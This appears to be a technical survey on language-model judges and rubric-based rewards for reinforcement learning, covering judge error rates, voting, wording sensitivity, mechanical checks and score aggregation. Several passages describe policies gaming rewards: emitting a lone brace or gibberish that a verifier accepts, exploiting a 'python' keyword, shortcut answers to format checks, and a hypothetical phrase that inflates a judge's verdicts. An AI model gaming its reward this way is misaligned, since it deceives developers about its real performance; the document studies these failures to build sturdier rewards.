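The physicians answered yes to 53.7% of the HealthBench checks, so plain accuracy isn't badly distorted here. But it doesn't distinguish false yeses from false noes. Luna has the lowest accuracy on HealthBench and also the fewest false yeses. The Decider is five points more accurate, but it approves more than twice as large a share of the failing responses. If the check is whether a response warns about an overdose, Luna may be the safer choice, although it would also withhold the reward from many responses that do give the warning.

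The judges' mistakes on the chemistry answers seem avoidable. *Autorubric* cites an older result of 86.8% on this dataset from RoBERTa, a much smaller language model that other researchers had trained on graded answers. In Rao and Callison-Burch's own test of Gemini 3 Flash, adding five graded examples to the prompt raised accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7%. The graders probably followed conventions that the criteria don't state but that a model can learn from examples.

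### Shared mistakes

When one judge is wrong, the others are often wrong in the same way. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident mistakes from each of seven datasets with mostly graded criteria (84 in total) and looked up the three language models' answers to the same questions. Of these 252 answers, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's mistake.

Some repetition would happen by chance, especially if all the judges tend to be strict. To estimate how much, the researchers measured how often each language model gave the same wrong answer on other responses with the same criterion and correct label. If the mistakes were independent, about 50.3% of the answers would have repeated Jev's.

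All but one of the 84 mistakes concern graded criteria, so the 96.0% is weak evidence about yes/no checks. A smaller sample from HealthBench is more informative. The language models repeated 12 of Jev's confident mistakes in 32 of 36 verdicts, compared with the 10 expected if their mistakes were independent of Jev's. Disagreement between physicians can't explain this, because they were unanimous on 11 of the 12. The language models repeated the Decider's mistakes less often, in 16 of 36 verdicts, compared with about 9 expected under independence.

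Shared mistakes limit what a vote among judges can achieve. If three judges are each right 77% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.77³ + 3 × 0.77² × 0.23 = 0.87

If they always fail on the same checks, the majority is right only 77% of the time. The next table repeats this calculation with the three language models' actual accuracies and compares the results with the majority votes that Rao and Callison-Burch computed.

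| | Best single language model | Majority, if mistakes were independent | Majority, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 79.2% | 87% | about 78% |
| HealthBench | 79.6% | 85% | about 77% |

The vote was slightly worse than the best single model on both datasets and required three times as many calls. More expensive models from the same companies also repeated most of Jev's confident mistakes, so upgrading the other judges doesn't make them independent.

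Voting sometimes helps. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested judges on research and coding agents' work and found that majority voting gave consistent but diminishing gains. A vote can remove mistakes that only one judge makes, or that one judge makes only occasionally, but not mistakes that most of the judges share. Agreement may be more useful for deciding which verdicts people should review. In Pan and colleagues' trial, unanimous verdicts were nearly always right, but on disputed cases a majority of four judges was right only 69.5% of the time, worse than o3 alone (79.9%). Even so, a review limited to disputed verdicts would miss most of Jev's confident HealthBench mistakes.

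### One check per call or the whole list

A judge can grade each check in a separate call or grade all the checks for a response in one call. Separate calls roughly halved the halo effect in Sunkavalli's essays. Pan and colleagues used items from both splits to test whether separate calls also make verdicts more accurate.

| Balanced accuracy | One check per call | Whole list in one call |
|---|---|---|
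| GPT-4.1, with reasoning | 82.2% | 70.4% |
| GPT-4.1, without reasoning | 75.5% | 63.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, with reasoning | 77.4% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, without reasoning | 69.0% | 61.0% |

Grading each check in a separate call gains 7 to 12 points, and so does reasoning for most of the combinations. But the benchmark exaggerates the benefit of separate calls, because the team included only items on which the four original judges disagreed when they graded whole lists. These are cases in which grading whole lists fails.

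The problem is worse for GPT-4.1. On the easy split, the reference answer is the verdict that all four judges, including GPT-4.1, gave when they graded the criterion in a separate call, with reasons. GPT-4.1's score of 95.7% on that split, in the same mode, therefore mostly measures how consistently it repeats its own verdicts. On the hard split, its accuracy is only 4 points higher with separate calls than with whole lists (63.2% against 59.0%), down from 16 points, and whole lists do better for two of the four types of instruction. Qwen2.5-32B, which had no part in the reference answers, gains 5 points from separate calls on the hard split. About 5 points is a safer estimate of the benefit than 12.

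A second experiment by the same team avoids these problems because it doesn't use the reference answers. Three judges scored one small model's responses to the same instructions. When they graded whole lists at once without reasoning, the model's score ranged from 55% with GPT-5.1 to 80% with GPT-4o. When they graded each item in a separate call with reasoning, the range narrowed to 62–74%. The experiment doesn't show how much of the narrowing came from separate calls and how much from reasoning, and judges can agree on a wrong answer, but a developer's results would at least depend less on the choice of judge.

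Rao and Callison-Burch tested their language models with both separate calls and whole lists, and their results suggest a smaller effect. With separate calls, Jev was significantly more accurate than a language model in four of 27 comparisons and significantly less accurate in four. When the language models graded whole lists, the counts were four and three. Jev's verdicts were the same in both cases, so if whole lists had lowered every language model's accuracy by 12 points, Jev would have been ahead in many more comparisons. Both teams recommend or prefer separate calls, but Rao and Callison-Burch's main conclusions would have been the same with whole lists.

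Separate calls also cost less than their number suggests. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, they required 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much. Most of the cost comes from the reasoning and explanations that the language models write for each criterion, whether the criteria are graded separately or together. Some providers also charge less for instructions repeated across calls. Even a gain of a few points may therefore be worth the extra cost.

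### How far people and judges agree

Disagreement between people limits how accurate a judge can be when measured against human labels. In one of Rao and Callison-Burch's datasets, three dialogue researchers answered yes/no questions about chatbot replies, such as whether a reply was understandable. Each researcher's answers matched those of the other two 90.0% of the time, while the five judges' accuracy ranged from 75.7% to 83.3%. The 90.0% figure somewhat overstates human agreement because it leaves out cases in which the other two researchers disagreed, but it still suggests that the judges have room to improve.

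Two to five physicians labelled each of the 406 HealthBench checks, giving 866 labels in total, so at least 352 checks had only two. For those checks, a majority means that both physicians agreed. That is stronger evidence than one physician's opinion, but it doesn't show whether a third would have objected. Developers who write their own medical checks should probably pay for a third label where the stakes are high.

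Judges also disagree with each other. In *Autorubric*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash both judged long research reports and agreed on 78.5% of 2,793 verdicts, with a kappa of about 0.53. Agreement was higher in Dixit and Hosseini's study of clinical rubrics, where pairs of models reached kappas of 0.74 to 0.88. Agreement seems to depend on the kind of criterion. For the research reports, the judges disagreed on 27.9% of criteria that required critical analysis, but on 14% to 15% of those about listing items or going into depth.

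Such disagreements accumulate in the total score when one judge is more lenient. OpenAI's research system met 62.0% of its weighted criteria with Claude as the judge and 77.1% with Gemini. The three systems ranked in the same order with both judges, but the gap between the top two was statistically significant only with Claude.

### Repeating and rewording the same check

A language model may return different verdicts on the same check, even when developers set it to always choose the most probable next token. In five passes over the chemistry answers, about 3% of Jev's verdicts changed at least once, all on checks where its average probability of yes was between 0.4 and 0.6. The Decider repeated every verdict in a second run minutes later. Luna repeated only 71 of 82 verdicts in a spot check, though most of these were on graded criteria.

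Repeatability matters when developers test different wordings, since some verdicts would have changed anyway. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, allowed for this. Their judges read a record of an AI agent's actions and decided whether it was safe under a written policy. The researchers ran each request three times without any change, and then reworded the policy without changing its meaning. Three people had to agree that the two versions were equivalent. The measure of interest is:

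excess changes = verdicts changed by rewording − verdicts changed by rerunning

Moving the exceptions to the start of the policy made DeepSeek-V3.2 change its verdicts 9.1 percentage points more often than when it graded with the same wording again. Restructuring the sentences raised the rate for Gemini 3 Flash by 10.4 points. GPT-5.4 mini changed 7% to 9% of its verdicts after each rewording, but it also changed 6.8% when nothing was different, so the rewording probably didn't cause most of those changes. A larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no increase over its own rate with unchanged wording, so better judges may largely solve this problem.

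The policies in that experiment are longer than a typical check and have more parts to rearrange, but Rao and Callison-Burch's results show that the wording around a short check matters too. They tested Jev and the Decider with the criterion alone and with an added instruction that defined "met" as the described thing being present in the response. On the chemistry answers, the instruction raised Jev's accuracy from 69.4% to 80.1% and cut its false-yes rate from 61.1% to 34.9%. On HealthBench, it lowered the Decider's accuracy from 79.6% to 71.9%.

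With Jev, the largest loss on any HealthBench criterion was 30.8 points, on one that requires a response to contain no harmful inaccuracies. This is probably because the criterion is met when something is absent, while the instruction defines "met" as something being present. Only a handful of responses had this criterion, but the problem could affect any check for whether a response avoids something, such as "Does it avoid repetition?"

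Wording can also change an evaluation's overall result. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) compared 12 versions of the instructions given to a judge that looks for harmful responses. With one judge, the measured share of harmful responses varied across versions by up to 24.2 percentage points overall, by 39.6 points for copyright, and not at all for harassment.

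*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested having a model clarify the wording until several judges agree. Across three datasets and five judges, clarification made the judges agree more with each other but not with people. This is a problem for Fan and Yoon's method of rewriting criteria, which relies on agreement with a panel of other models. Human labels are needed to tell whether a new wording produces better verdicts.

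### Yes/no answers against graded scales

Wang and colleagues chose yes/no labels because people find it hard to separate a 3 from a 4 on a rating scale. *Autorubric* includes a dataset of 100 synthetic chatbot conversations with both yes/no and multi-level criteria. Gemini 3 Flash graded the conversations and matched the reference label 87.0% of the time on the one yes/no criterion, factual accuracy. On the four multi-level criteria, which include naturalness and helpfulness, it chose the exact level only 38% to 58% of the time, but was within one level 85% to 93% of the time.

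This doesn't show that yes/no grading is more reliable. Guessing right is easier with two options than with several, and factual accuracy may be easier to judge than naturalness. A fair test would have the same judge apply the same criterion in both formats, then compare both sets of answers with labels from the same people. Neither *Autorubric* nor the later study of decision models includes this test.

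A graded scale can also be a better source of rewards than its exact accuracy suggests. In Rao and Callison-Burch's data, Jev chose the exact level for only 13.4% of its marks on learners' essays and scored about one level too low on average, but its total scores correlated at 0.70 with the essays' overall human scores. GRPO learns only from differences within a group, so a judge that marks every response one level too low gives the same training signal as one that marks them correctly, as long as no response belongs at the lowest level.

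A strict judge affects a yes/no check more than a graded scale. If the judge answers no for every borderline response, the reward no longer distinguishes borderline responses from bad ones. Using the probability of yes, as Wang and colleagues do, can preserve some of that difference. A graded scale would add little when checking a simple fact, such as whether a response states the maximum daily dose. Whether a yes/no check or a graded scale is better for judging clarity is still an open question.

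### A validation procedure

A team can test its judge before training with a few days of labelling. The numbers below are suggestions.

The team first sorts its checks by type, such as facts, required content, order and tone. For each type, it collects 1,000 responses from the policy it is about to train and runs the judge on all of them. It then draws a random sample from the yes verdicts and another from the no verdicts. Choosing cases where several judges disagree would distort the estimate, as it does in RubricEval. Two people label each sampled response without seeing the judge's verdict, and a third settles disagreements. The team should report how often the first two agreed, because low agreement may mean the check is too vague.

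The sample then has to be scaled back up to the 1,000 responses. Suppose the judge resembles the strict one in the opening example and gives 800 yeses and 200 noes. People label 600 of the yeses and find that 15 should have been noes, or 2.5%. They label all 200 noes and find that 120 should have been yeses. The estimates are:

| | Pass, according to people | Fail, according to people |
|---|---|---|
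| Judge's yes (800) | 780 | 20 |
| Judge's no (200) | 120 | 80 |

The false-yes rate is 20% (20 of 100), and the false-no rate is 13% (120 of 900). Most of the labels go to yes verdicts because false yeses are rare among them but have a large effect on the result. With 600 labels, the false-yes rate is uncertain by roughly plus or minus 8 percentage points. With 200, it could be anywhere from about 3% to 32%.

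Next, the team sends each request three times and counts how often two runs give different verdicts. It also writes three new wordings of each check, has people confirm that the meaning is the same, and counts how often rewording changes the verdict. It then subtracts the rate of change between identical runs from the rate of change between wordings. If the difference is more than about 2% of verdicts, the team should look for the phrase that causes it.

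The rewording test needs a control, because a judge that ignored the check entirely would pass the test. Weng and colleagues therefore also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one. This changed between 32% and 71% of the verdicts, nearly always from unsafe to safe, so the verdicts did depend on the policy. For a check on whether a response states the maximum daily dose, the control could ask about the maximum weekly dose instead, which should change most yes verdicts to no.

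These error rates apply only to responses like the ones in the sample, and training changes what the policy writes. The team should draw new responses from the policy at several points during training and have people label another 600 yes verdicts each time. If people rejected 2.5% of the yeses before training and reject 12% later, the judge has become less reliable on the responses it now grades, even if its verdicts on the original sample haven't changed.

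## Replacing judgement with mechanical checks where possible

Developers can make a reward more reliable by using a language model as a judge only for checks that a simpler method can't settle. For example, a short program can count the words in a response without the errors a language model can make.

### Four ways to settle a check

Suppose the user who asked about paracetamol also wanted fewer than 100 words, with the daily maximum on a line beginning "Maximum:". A rubric might contain these ten checks:

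| Check | Settled by |
|---|---|
| Is it under 100 words? | code |
| Does one line begin with "Maximum:"? | code |
| Does it avoid repeating any sentence word for word? | code |
| Is the single dose it gives between 500 mg and 1 g? | comparison with a reference |
| Is the shortest interval it gives at least four hours? | comparison with a reference |
| Is the daily maximum it gives 4 g? | comparison with a reference |
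| Does it warn that many cold remedies also contain paracetamol? | quotation |
| Does it advise getting medical help after an overdose? | quotation |
| Is the language clear? | opinion |
| Is the tone calm without playing down the risk? | opinion |

Checking a figure against a reference means extracting it from the response and then comparing it with the correct one. A program can do the comparison exactly, and can also extract the figure if the response follows the required format. In free text, a language model usually has to extract the figure, and may have to convert "eight 500 mg tablets" into 4 grams, so the extraction may contain errors.

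For the quotation checks, the judge must copy out the passage that supports a yes, and a program searches for that passage in the response. Wang and colleagues used the same kind of string matching on their annotators' comments. The search catches a yes based on an invented passage, but the judge still has to decide whether a real passage amounts to a warning. The judge can't support a no with a quotation, because a missing warning leaves nothing to quote, so the requirement should reduce false yeses but not false noes.

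*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) fixes in advance the type of evidence each checklist item requires and applies the same rule to every text, so the judge can't accept weaker evidence for one response than for another. Developers also have to decide how to score an item when there is no evidence. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026), a judge checks a coding agent's work for 28 faults, such as tests that can't fail, and records a fault only when it finds specific evidence, so missing evidence counts in the agent's favour. The paracetamol rubric counts missing evidence against the response, which is the safer default for a reward.

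Developers can sometimes turn a subjective question into a mechanical check by rewriting it. For example, "Is the language clear?" might become "Is every sentence under 25 words?" The new check gives the same result every time, but it measures sentence length rather than clarity. For *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, experts rewrote subjective items as concrete properties that code could test. A coding agent wrote the programs and looked for mismatches with the rubric, and the experts then inspected the logic item by item.

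### Errors in mathematics verifiers

Programs that compare an answer with a reference can reject many correct answers, even in mathematics. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular answer-checking programs on problems from four training datasets. More than 99% of the answers the programs accepted were correct. But they rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and 22% on the hardest dataset, often because the answer was in an unexpected form (0.5π instead of 90°, for example). On general science questions, one program accepted only 47% of correct answers.

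The team then added a small language model to recheck every answer the program rejected. A policy trained with this combination averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, versus 55.0% for one trained with the program alone. Training took about a quarter longer.

Next, they trained the small model to be a better verifier. Of the correct answers the program had rejected, it now recognised 62% instead of 49%, and more of the answers it accepted were correct. But after about 450 steps of training with this verifier, the policy learned to output a single opening brace or a long string of gibberish, which the verifier accepted. The reward rose sharply while the policy's real accuracy fell. Even the best version from that run averaged only 55.6%, so the more accurate verifier had produced a worse policy.

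A verifier that gives its verdict without first writing out its reasoning was much harder to fool than the trained reasoning verifier. Across six kinds of attack, it accepted at most 1.1% of the fake answers, while the reasoning verifier accepted up to 35%. Its rewards also stayed accurate throughout a training run. Wang and colleagues' one-token judge has the same format, so it may be a safer source of rewards than the reasoning judge they used in their main experiment. This is only a guess, because judging clarity is a different task from comparing two answers.

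*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors. In one study, four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of correct answers in rewritten form. Checkers sometimes accept wrong answers too. One accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or more. Tests for code are often too lenient. For 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, an attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

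The survey's main conclusion is that the frequency of errors matters less than whether the policy can exploit them. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and the policy's final score fell only from 75.85% to 72.02%. In another, the verifier wrongly rewarded responses that contained the keyword "python", which a policy can easily learn to write, and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%.

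This favours programs whose mistakes are mostly rejections of correct answers. Adding a language model recovers some of those answers but introduces errors that a policy can exploit, so developers should add one only where the recovered answers are worth that risk. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), a strong model verifier mattered more for training when the answers were harder to verify, so a program is probably enough when the answers are plain numbers.

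### Routing each criterion separately

Most rubrics mix criteria that a program can settle with others that it can't. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, published in May, sort the criteria one by one. They train a policy to answer questions about images, and their procedure has three steps:

1. Several strong models write a rubric from the question, the image and any reference answer. If a criterion depends on a value that a program can compare, such as a time, a number or a position in the image, they attach a comparison function and the target value.
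2. For each of these criteria, a smaller language model finds the value in the policy's response, and the program compares it with the target.
3. For the remaining criteria, the same smaller model acts as a judge. It compares the response with a reference text and gives 0, 0.5 or 1.

The smaller model never receives the image, because it might work out the answer itself and attribute that answer to the response. When it extracts a value, it doesn't receive the target either, because it might copy the target instead of reading the response.

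Yu and colleagues also forbid the rubric writers to present a judgement as a mechanical check. For example, a model could decide whether a response correctly places a man in a red hat to the left of a bicycle, and a program could then confirm that the model's output was "true". The program would add nothing, because the model would already have made the judgement.

One of their examples asks which part of a coal-fired power plant uses coal and water to make steam. The response described "the main heat exchange vessel" at length but never named the boiler. The extractor found no answer, so the program returned 0. A judge gave full credit, even though it wrote in its explanation that the word "boiler" was missing.

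The team tested each part of the design by scoring 1,000 ordinary responses and 1,000 deliberately bad ones, 250 of each bad type. The table shows accuracy on the ordinary responses and false-yes rates on the bad ones.

| Set-up | Ordinary, accuracy | No final answer | Irrelevant | Wrong but plausible | Written to fool the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.0% | 11.5% | 1.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
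| Model receives the image | 94.9% | 14.1% | 2.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| Model receives the targets | 94.6% | 15.7% | 1.9% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No comparison program | 95.3% | 15.1% | 1.9% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

The program and the hidden targets help most when a response gives no final answer or tries to fool the model. On ordinary responses, removing the program slightly raised accuracy, so a test on those alone would not have shown the benefit. Hiding the image makes a smaller difference, and some of the gaps are small enough to be chance.

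The full method still gives many false yeses to responses written to fool it. The rate was 21.4% for criteria with a comparison program and 13.7% for those left to the judge, although the judge did worse on the other three types of bad response. The policy can get a false yes from the comparison only by fooling the model that supplies the value.

Training with the method beat training with ordinary verifiable rewards on each of three training sets, by 0.8 to 1.7 points averaged over 15 benchmarks. Besides routing, the method used richer rubrics and a different way of combining scores, and the team did not train policies with each part removed in turn. So the audit shows that routing makes the reward harder to fool, but not how much routing contributed to the better policies.

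Yu and colleagues also give a rare figure for how many criteria a program can help check. In their reward model's training data, 61.1% of 58,224 criteria had a comparison function, though a model still has to extract each value to be compared. The data consists of questions about images, many with short factual answers, so the share is probably much lower for letters or advice.

### Programs alongside a judge

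In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan and colleagues ask a model to write a program for a checklist item only if the model is highly confident that code can verify the requirement exactly. The program returns 0 or 100, and they average this with the judge's score for the same item. If a response must contain the letter R three times and doesn't, the program gives 0, but a judge that miscounted and gave 90 would raise the item's score to 45.

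Averaging the program's and the judge's scores is a poor way to check letter counts, but it helps when the program tests too little. For example, when one prompt asked for a Spanish translation, a garbled response in several languages got 100 from the program and 0 from the judge.

The benefit of the programs is uncertain. On FollowBench, a benchmark of prompts with several constraints, the instruction-tuned policy met every constraint in 75.3% of cases when training used both the programs and the judge. It scored 73.8% without the programs and 73.6% without the judge. But removing the programs raised the score on format constraints, where code should help most, from 64.0% to 68.7%. Viswanathan and colleagues also trained a base model that had no instruction training, and it scored higher without the programs (55.3%) than with them (51.7%).

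*IFDecorator* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) adds a check on whether the response does what the user wanted. In its example, a user asks for a blog title in double angle brackets, and the policy returns just the word "title" in those brackets. The program finds the brackets and passes the response. With the added check, a response gets a reward of 1 only if it passes every program, a judge finds that it meets every yes/no criterion, and a model asked separately finds that it fulfils the user's intent.

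The team measured cheating with separate prompts that tempt the policy into such shortcuts, and kept the results out of the reward. The intent check cut the rate of shortcuts from 14.5% to 7.6%. With programs alone, the rate peaked at 65.7%. A policy trained without the intent check still scored 90.0% on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that code can verify, so the IFEval score would not have revealed the problem.

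Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) measured the loss from grading with a judge instead of code in *Soft-SVeRL*. They trained the same policy on instructions that code can check, and varied both the list of checks and the grader. The policy scored 73.9% on IFEval before training, and the table gives its scores after 200 steps.

| List of checks | Grader | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| True constraints | code | 87.2% |
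| True constraints | larger judge | 86.6% |
| True constraints | smaller judge | 85.9% |
| Written by a model | larger judge | 84.0% |
| Written by a model | smaller judge | 82.4% |

Replacing code with a judge lowered scores by only about a point, and replacing the true constraints with a model's list lowered them by another 2.6 to 3.5 points. When the policy graded itself with a model-written list, it did not improve. So for simple constraints, a good judge can come close to code, and improving the list may help more than improving the grader. These results don't show that the judge would do as well on clarity, where no program can supply the right answer.

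### The cost of favouring mechanical checks

If a developer keeps only the first six checks in the paracetamol rubric, the policy gets no reward for mentioning cold remedies or writing clearly. Even if all ten stay, the mechanical checks can have more influence than their weights suggest, because a judge's errors narrow the gap between the average rewards for meeting a check and for failing it. For an exact word count, the gap is 1. If the judge of clarity passes 30% of unclear responses and fails 30% of clear ones, the gap is only 0.4 (1 − 0.3 − 0.3). With equal weights, getting under the word limit then raises the expected reward 2.5 times as much as becoming clear does. A policy will tend to learn the word limit first, although the user may care more about clarity.

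In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) estimated how far programs can capture what people value. They collected 2.8 million texts that people had accepted, rejected, voted on or given prizes to, in seven fields from mathematics to humour. For each of 42 tasks, they trained three models to predict these choices. The first used only the programs' results, the second also used a judge's scores on written criteria, and the third could also learn directly from the text. The programs accounted for between 13% and 80% of the preference that the third model could predict.

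Programs that check correctness were surprisingly bad at predicting which answers were accepted on a mathematics forum. Given one accepted and one unaccepted answer, a model using these checks would rank the accepted one higher at most 55% of the time, barely better than chance. A model using written criteria, such as whether every step of the argument is justified, would do so 65% to 66% of the time. This doesn't show that correctness is unimportant, because perhaps most of the answers were correct, or the programs couldn't recognise correctness in free text. But a reward based on those programs would miss much of what made people choose an answer.

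The team also found that the more a preference model emphasised stated criteria, the less it captured people's unstated preferences. This applies whether a program or a judge grades the criteria, so moving a check from code to a judge doesn't fully solve the problem.

A developer who replaces "Is the language clear?" with a limit on sentence length should keep the original question for testing. Before training, people can compare responses that pass the length check with responses that fail it and say which are clearer. They should repeat the comparison during training, because the model can learn to meet the limit by breaking its sentences into fragments. If the responses that pass are no longer clearer, the developer should put the original question back into the reward, even though graders answer it less reliably.

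## Combining many answers into one reward

After code and a judge have answered every check, each response has a list of verdicts, but GRPO requires a single number per response. The rule for combining the verdicts can change which response scores highest, even if the verdicts stay the same.

### The weighted share

The usual rule adds up the weights of all checks that got a yes and divides by the highest possible total:

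score = sum of the weights of checks with a yes / sum of the positive weights

A check for a fault has a negative weight, so a yes lowers the score. The table applies the formula to the paracetamol response from the first section. The weights are invented, and a yes on the repetition check now means that the response repeats itself.

| Check | Weight | Verdict | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the facts accurate? | 5 | yes | 5 |
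| Does it state the maximum daily dose? | 5 | no | 0 |
| Does it warn about cold remedies? | 4 | no | 0 |
| Is the language clear? | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Does it repeat itself? | −2 | yes | −2 |

The score is (5 + 2 − 2) / (5 + 5 + 4 + 2) = 5/16, or 0.31. With equal weights, it was 0.40.

The formula in *Rubrics as Rewards* divides by the sum of all the weights, including negative ones. Here that sum would be 14, so a perfect response would score 16/14, or 1.14. In their experiments, Gunjal and colleagues avoided this by giving every category a positive weight: 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. The choice of denominator hardly matters under GRPO, because all responses to a prompt share it and it cancels when the algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation.

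The relative weights don't cancel, but the evidence on how much they matter is mixed. Policies trained by Gunjal and colleagues scored 37.2% on HealthBench when the rubrics had importance labels and 38.8% without them. Keeping only the essential items lowered the score to 34.9%. By contrast, *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) reports a clear benefit from weights, which it derives by having a language model compare criteria in pairs and pick the more important one. These weights predicted preferences up to 5.79% better than equal weights did. They also raised a small policy's win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of chat responses, by 40.87% over the starting model, compared with 14.12% for equal weights.

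The paper warns that the weighting model may be unable to identify which criteria matter in fields such as healthcare. That might explain why model-written labels didn't help on HealthBench. The method also scales poorly to long lists, since ten criteria require 45 comparisons.

### What judging errors do to the total

Suppose a response truly meets a share q of its equally weighted checks, all phrased so that yes is good. The judge has a false-yes rate of a and a false-no rate of b. It returns yes on a fraction 1 − b of the checks that the response meets and on a fraction a of those it fails, so:

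average score = q(1 − b) + (1 − q)a = a + q(1 − a − b)

Errors therefore raise the lowest expected score from 0 to a and multiply every expected difference between responses by 1 − a − b. With ten checks, a = 0.10 and b = 0.05, a response that meets eight checks scores 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.78 on average, and one that meets six scores 0.61. The expected gap is 0.17 instead of 0.20.

Errors also make individual scores vary around these averages. If the errors are independent, each check that a response meets adds b(1 − b) = 0.0475 to the variance of the number of yeses, and each check that it fails adds a(1 − a) = 0.09. The variance is 0.56 for the better response and 0.645 for the worse one. The difference between their scores averages 1.7 yeses, with a standard deviation of √1.205, or about 1.1. By the normal approximation, the worse response scores higher about 6% of the time. The approximation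 ignores ties, which are common with ten checks. An exact calculation shows the worse response scoring higher in 2.6% of cases and tying in 9.9%. With 40 checks and the same rates, the normal approximation gives the worse response a 0.1% chance of scoring higher.

A real judge's error rates differ from check to check. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, call the factor 1 − a − b the "reward gain" of a criterion. With a small open model as the judge, the gains averaged 0.71, with a standard deviation of about 0.37. They estimated each gain from one group of responses, so some of this spread is probably sampling noise. Still, equally weighted criteria clearly had unequal influence on the reward.

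Rescaling the criteria so that all of them had the same gain made the ranking worse when Fan and colleagues tried it. The share of groups in which every response was in the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, although they rescaled using the true labels, which a developer wouldn't normally have. The judge can barely assess a criterion with a low gain, and dividing by a small gain magnifies the noise in its verdicts.

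Errors that occur together do more harm than independent ones. Suppose an extreme halo effect in which, for one response in ten, the judge answers yes to every check the response fails, and for one in twenty, it answers no to every check the response meets. Each check still has error rates of 0.10 and 0.05, and the expected gap is still 0.17. But the worse response now scores higher 13% of the time instead of 2.6%. Adding more checks doesn't help, and neither does adding a second judge that makes the same mistakes.

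The most dangerous errors are those the policy can cause. Suppose it learns that ending with "This covers all the relevant safety advice" raises the judge's false-yes rate to 0.90. A response that meets six checks and uses the phrase then scores 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.93 on average, well above the 0.78 for a response that meets eight without it. The weaker response scores higher whenever the phrase raises the false-yes rate above about 0.53. GRPO would then reinforce the phrase because it appears in the highest-scoring responses.

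### All-or-nothing scores and vetoes

A weighted share can hide a serious failure. A response that gives the daily maximum as twelve tablets instead of eight could pass the other nine checks and score 0.9. All-or-nothing scoring prevents this by giving a reward of 1 only if every check gets a yes.

This rule is very sensitive to false noes. If the judge answers yes 95% of the time when a check is met, a perfect response passes all ten checks only 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). A response that fails one check passes 6.3% of the time (0.10 × 0.95⁹), so the rule still separates the two well on average. The bigger problem is that the policy may rarely receive a reward. If it meets each check 80% of the time, independently, the judge returns ten yeses for 8% of its responses. In a group of four responses, the size Wang and colleagues used, all four would then get zero 71% of the time, and the policy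 would learn nothing from that group. With 16 responses per group, this would still happen 25% of the time.

A veto applies the same idea only to serious failures. The developer computes the weighted share but sets the reward to zero if the response fails a designated check, such as the one for a safe daily maximum. If a response would score 0.9 on the other checks, then with a veto and the same error rates, its average reward is 0.86 if the dose is safe and 0.09 if it isn't. If dose safety were an ordinary check worth a tenth of the total, it would change the average reward by only 0.085.

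Vetoes also accumulate errors, though more slowly. Three vetoes would wrongly reject 14% of responses that actually satisfy all three. Vetoes are best reserved for a few checks with very low error rates, ideally ones a program can settle. If every response in a group fails the veto, the policy also gets no indication of which one came closest.

### One score from a judge that has read the list

Developers can also let the judge weigh the items. Gunjal and colleagues compared two versions of their method on medical and scientific questions. In the explicit version, the judge answers each item separately and a program computes the weighted share of items met. In the implicit version, the judge reads the response together with the whole rubric and its importance labels, and gives one rating from 1 to 10. GPT-4o-mini was the judge for both, and the policy wrote 16 responses per prompt.

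The implicit version had the best results overall. Gunjal and colleagues conclude that fixed weighted sums offer more control but "can be brittle". They leave the choice to developers because fixed sums are easier to interpret.

The result doesn't show that weighted sums are a poor idea in general. The team chose the weights by hand, and the wording of the pitfalls may have put the explicit version at a disadvantage. With a positive weight of 0.9, a yes to an ambiguous item such as "Does not mention the risks" could reward the fault. A judge that saw the label "pitfall" alongside the other items could work out what the item meant. A cleaner comparison would use the same separate verdicts in both versions, combined by a formula in one and by a judge in the other.

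The implicit version also loses much of the benefit of separate checks. If the paracetamol response gets a 7, the developer again can't see whether the judge detected the missing maximum. Without separate verdicts to compare with human labels, nobody can measure a particular check's false-yes rate. A developer could still train on the implicit score and run the separate checks on a sample of responses to see what the score misses.

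### How the form of the score changes the update

Two scoring methods can rank responses identically and still train a policy differently, because GRPO also uses the distances between the responses' scores. Suppose four responses to one prompt all do well on a single check, and the judge gives yes a probability between 0.90 and 0.99 for each. The table shows each response's advantage under three kinds of reward.

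| Probability of yes | Yes = 1, no = 0 | The probability itself | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | −1.34 | −1.04 |
| 0.93 | 0 | −0.45 | −0.61 |
| 0.96 | 0 | +0.45 | +0.04 |
| 0.99 | 0 | +1.34 | +1.60 |

With 0/1 rewards, all four responses get a 1 and the policy learns nothing. Wang and colleagues instead use log-odds, which concentrate the positive update on the best response. When all the responses are poor, the worst one gets a large negative advantage and most of the others get a small positive one. They argue that this helps the policy focus on its best responses when it is doing well and explore alternatives when it isn't.

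A simulation tested the effect on 10,000 groups, each with 16 probabilities of yes. The next table gives the average size of a response's advantage relative to its group's average, ignoring its sign.

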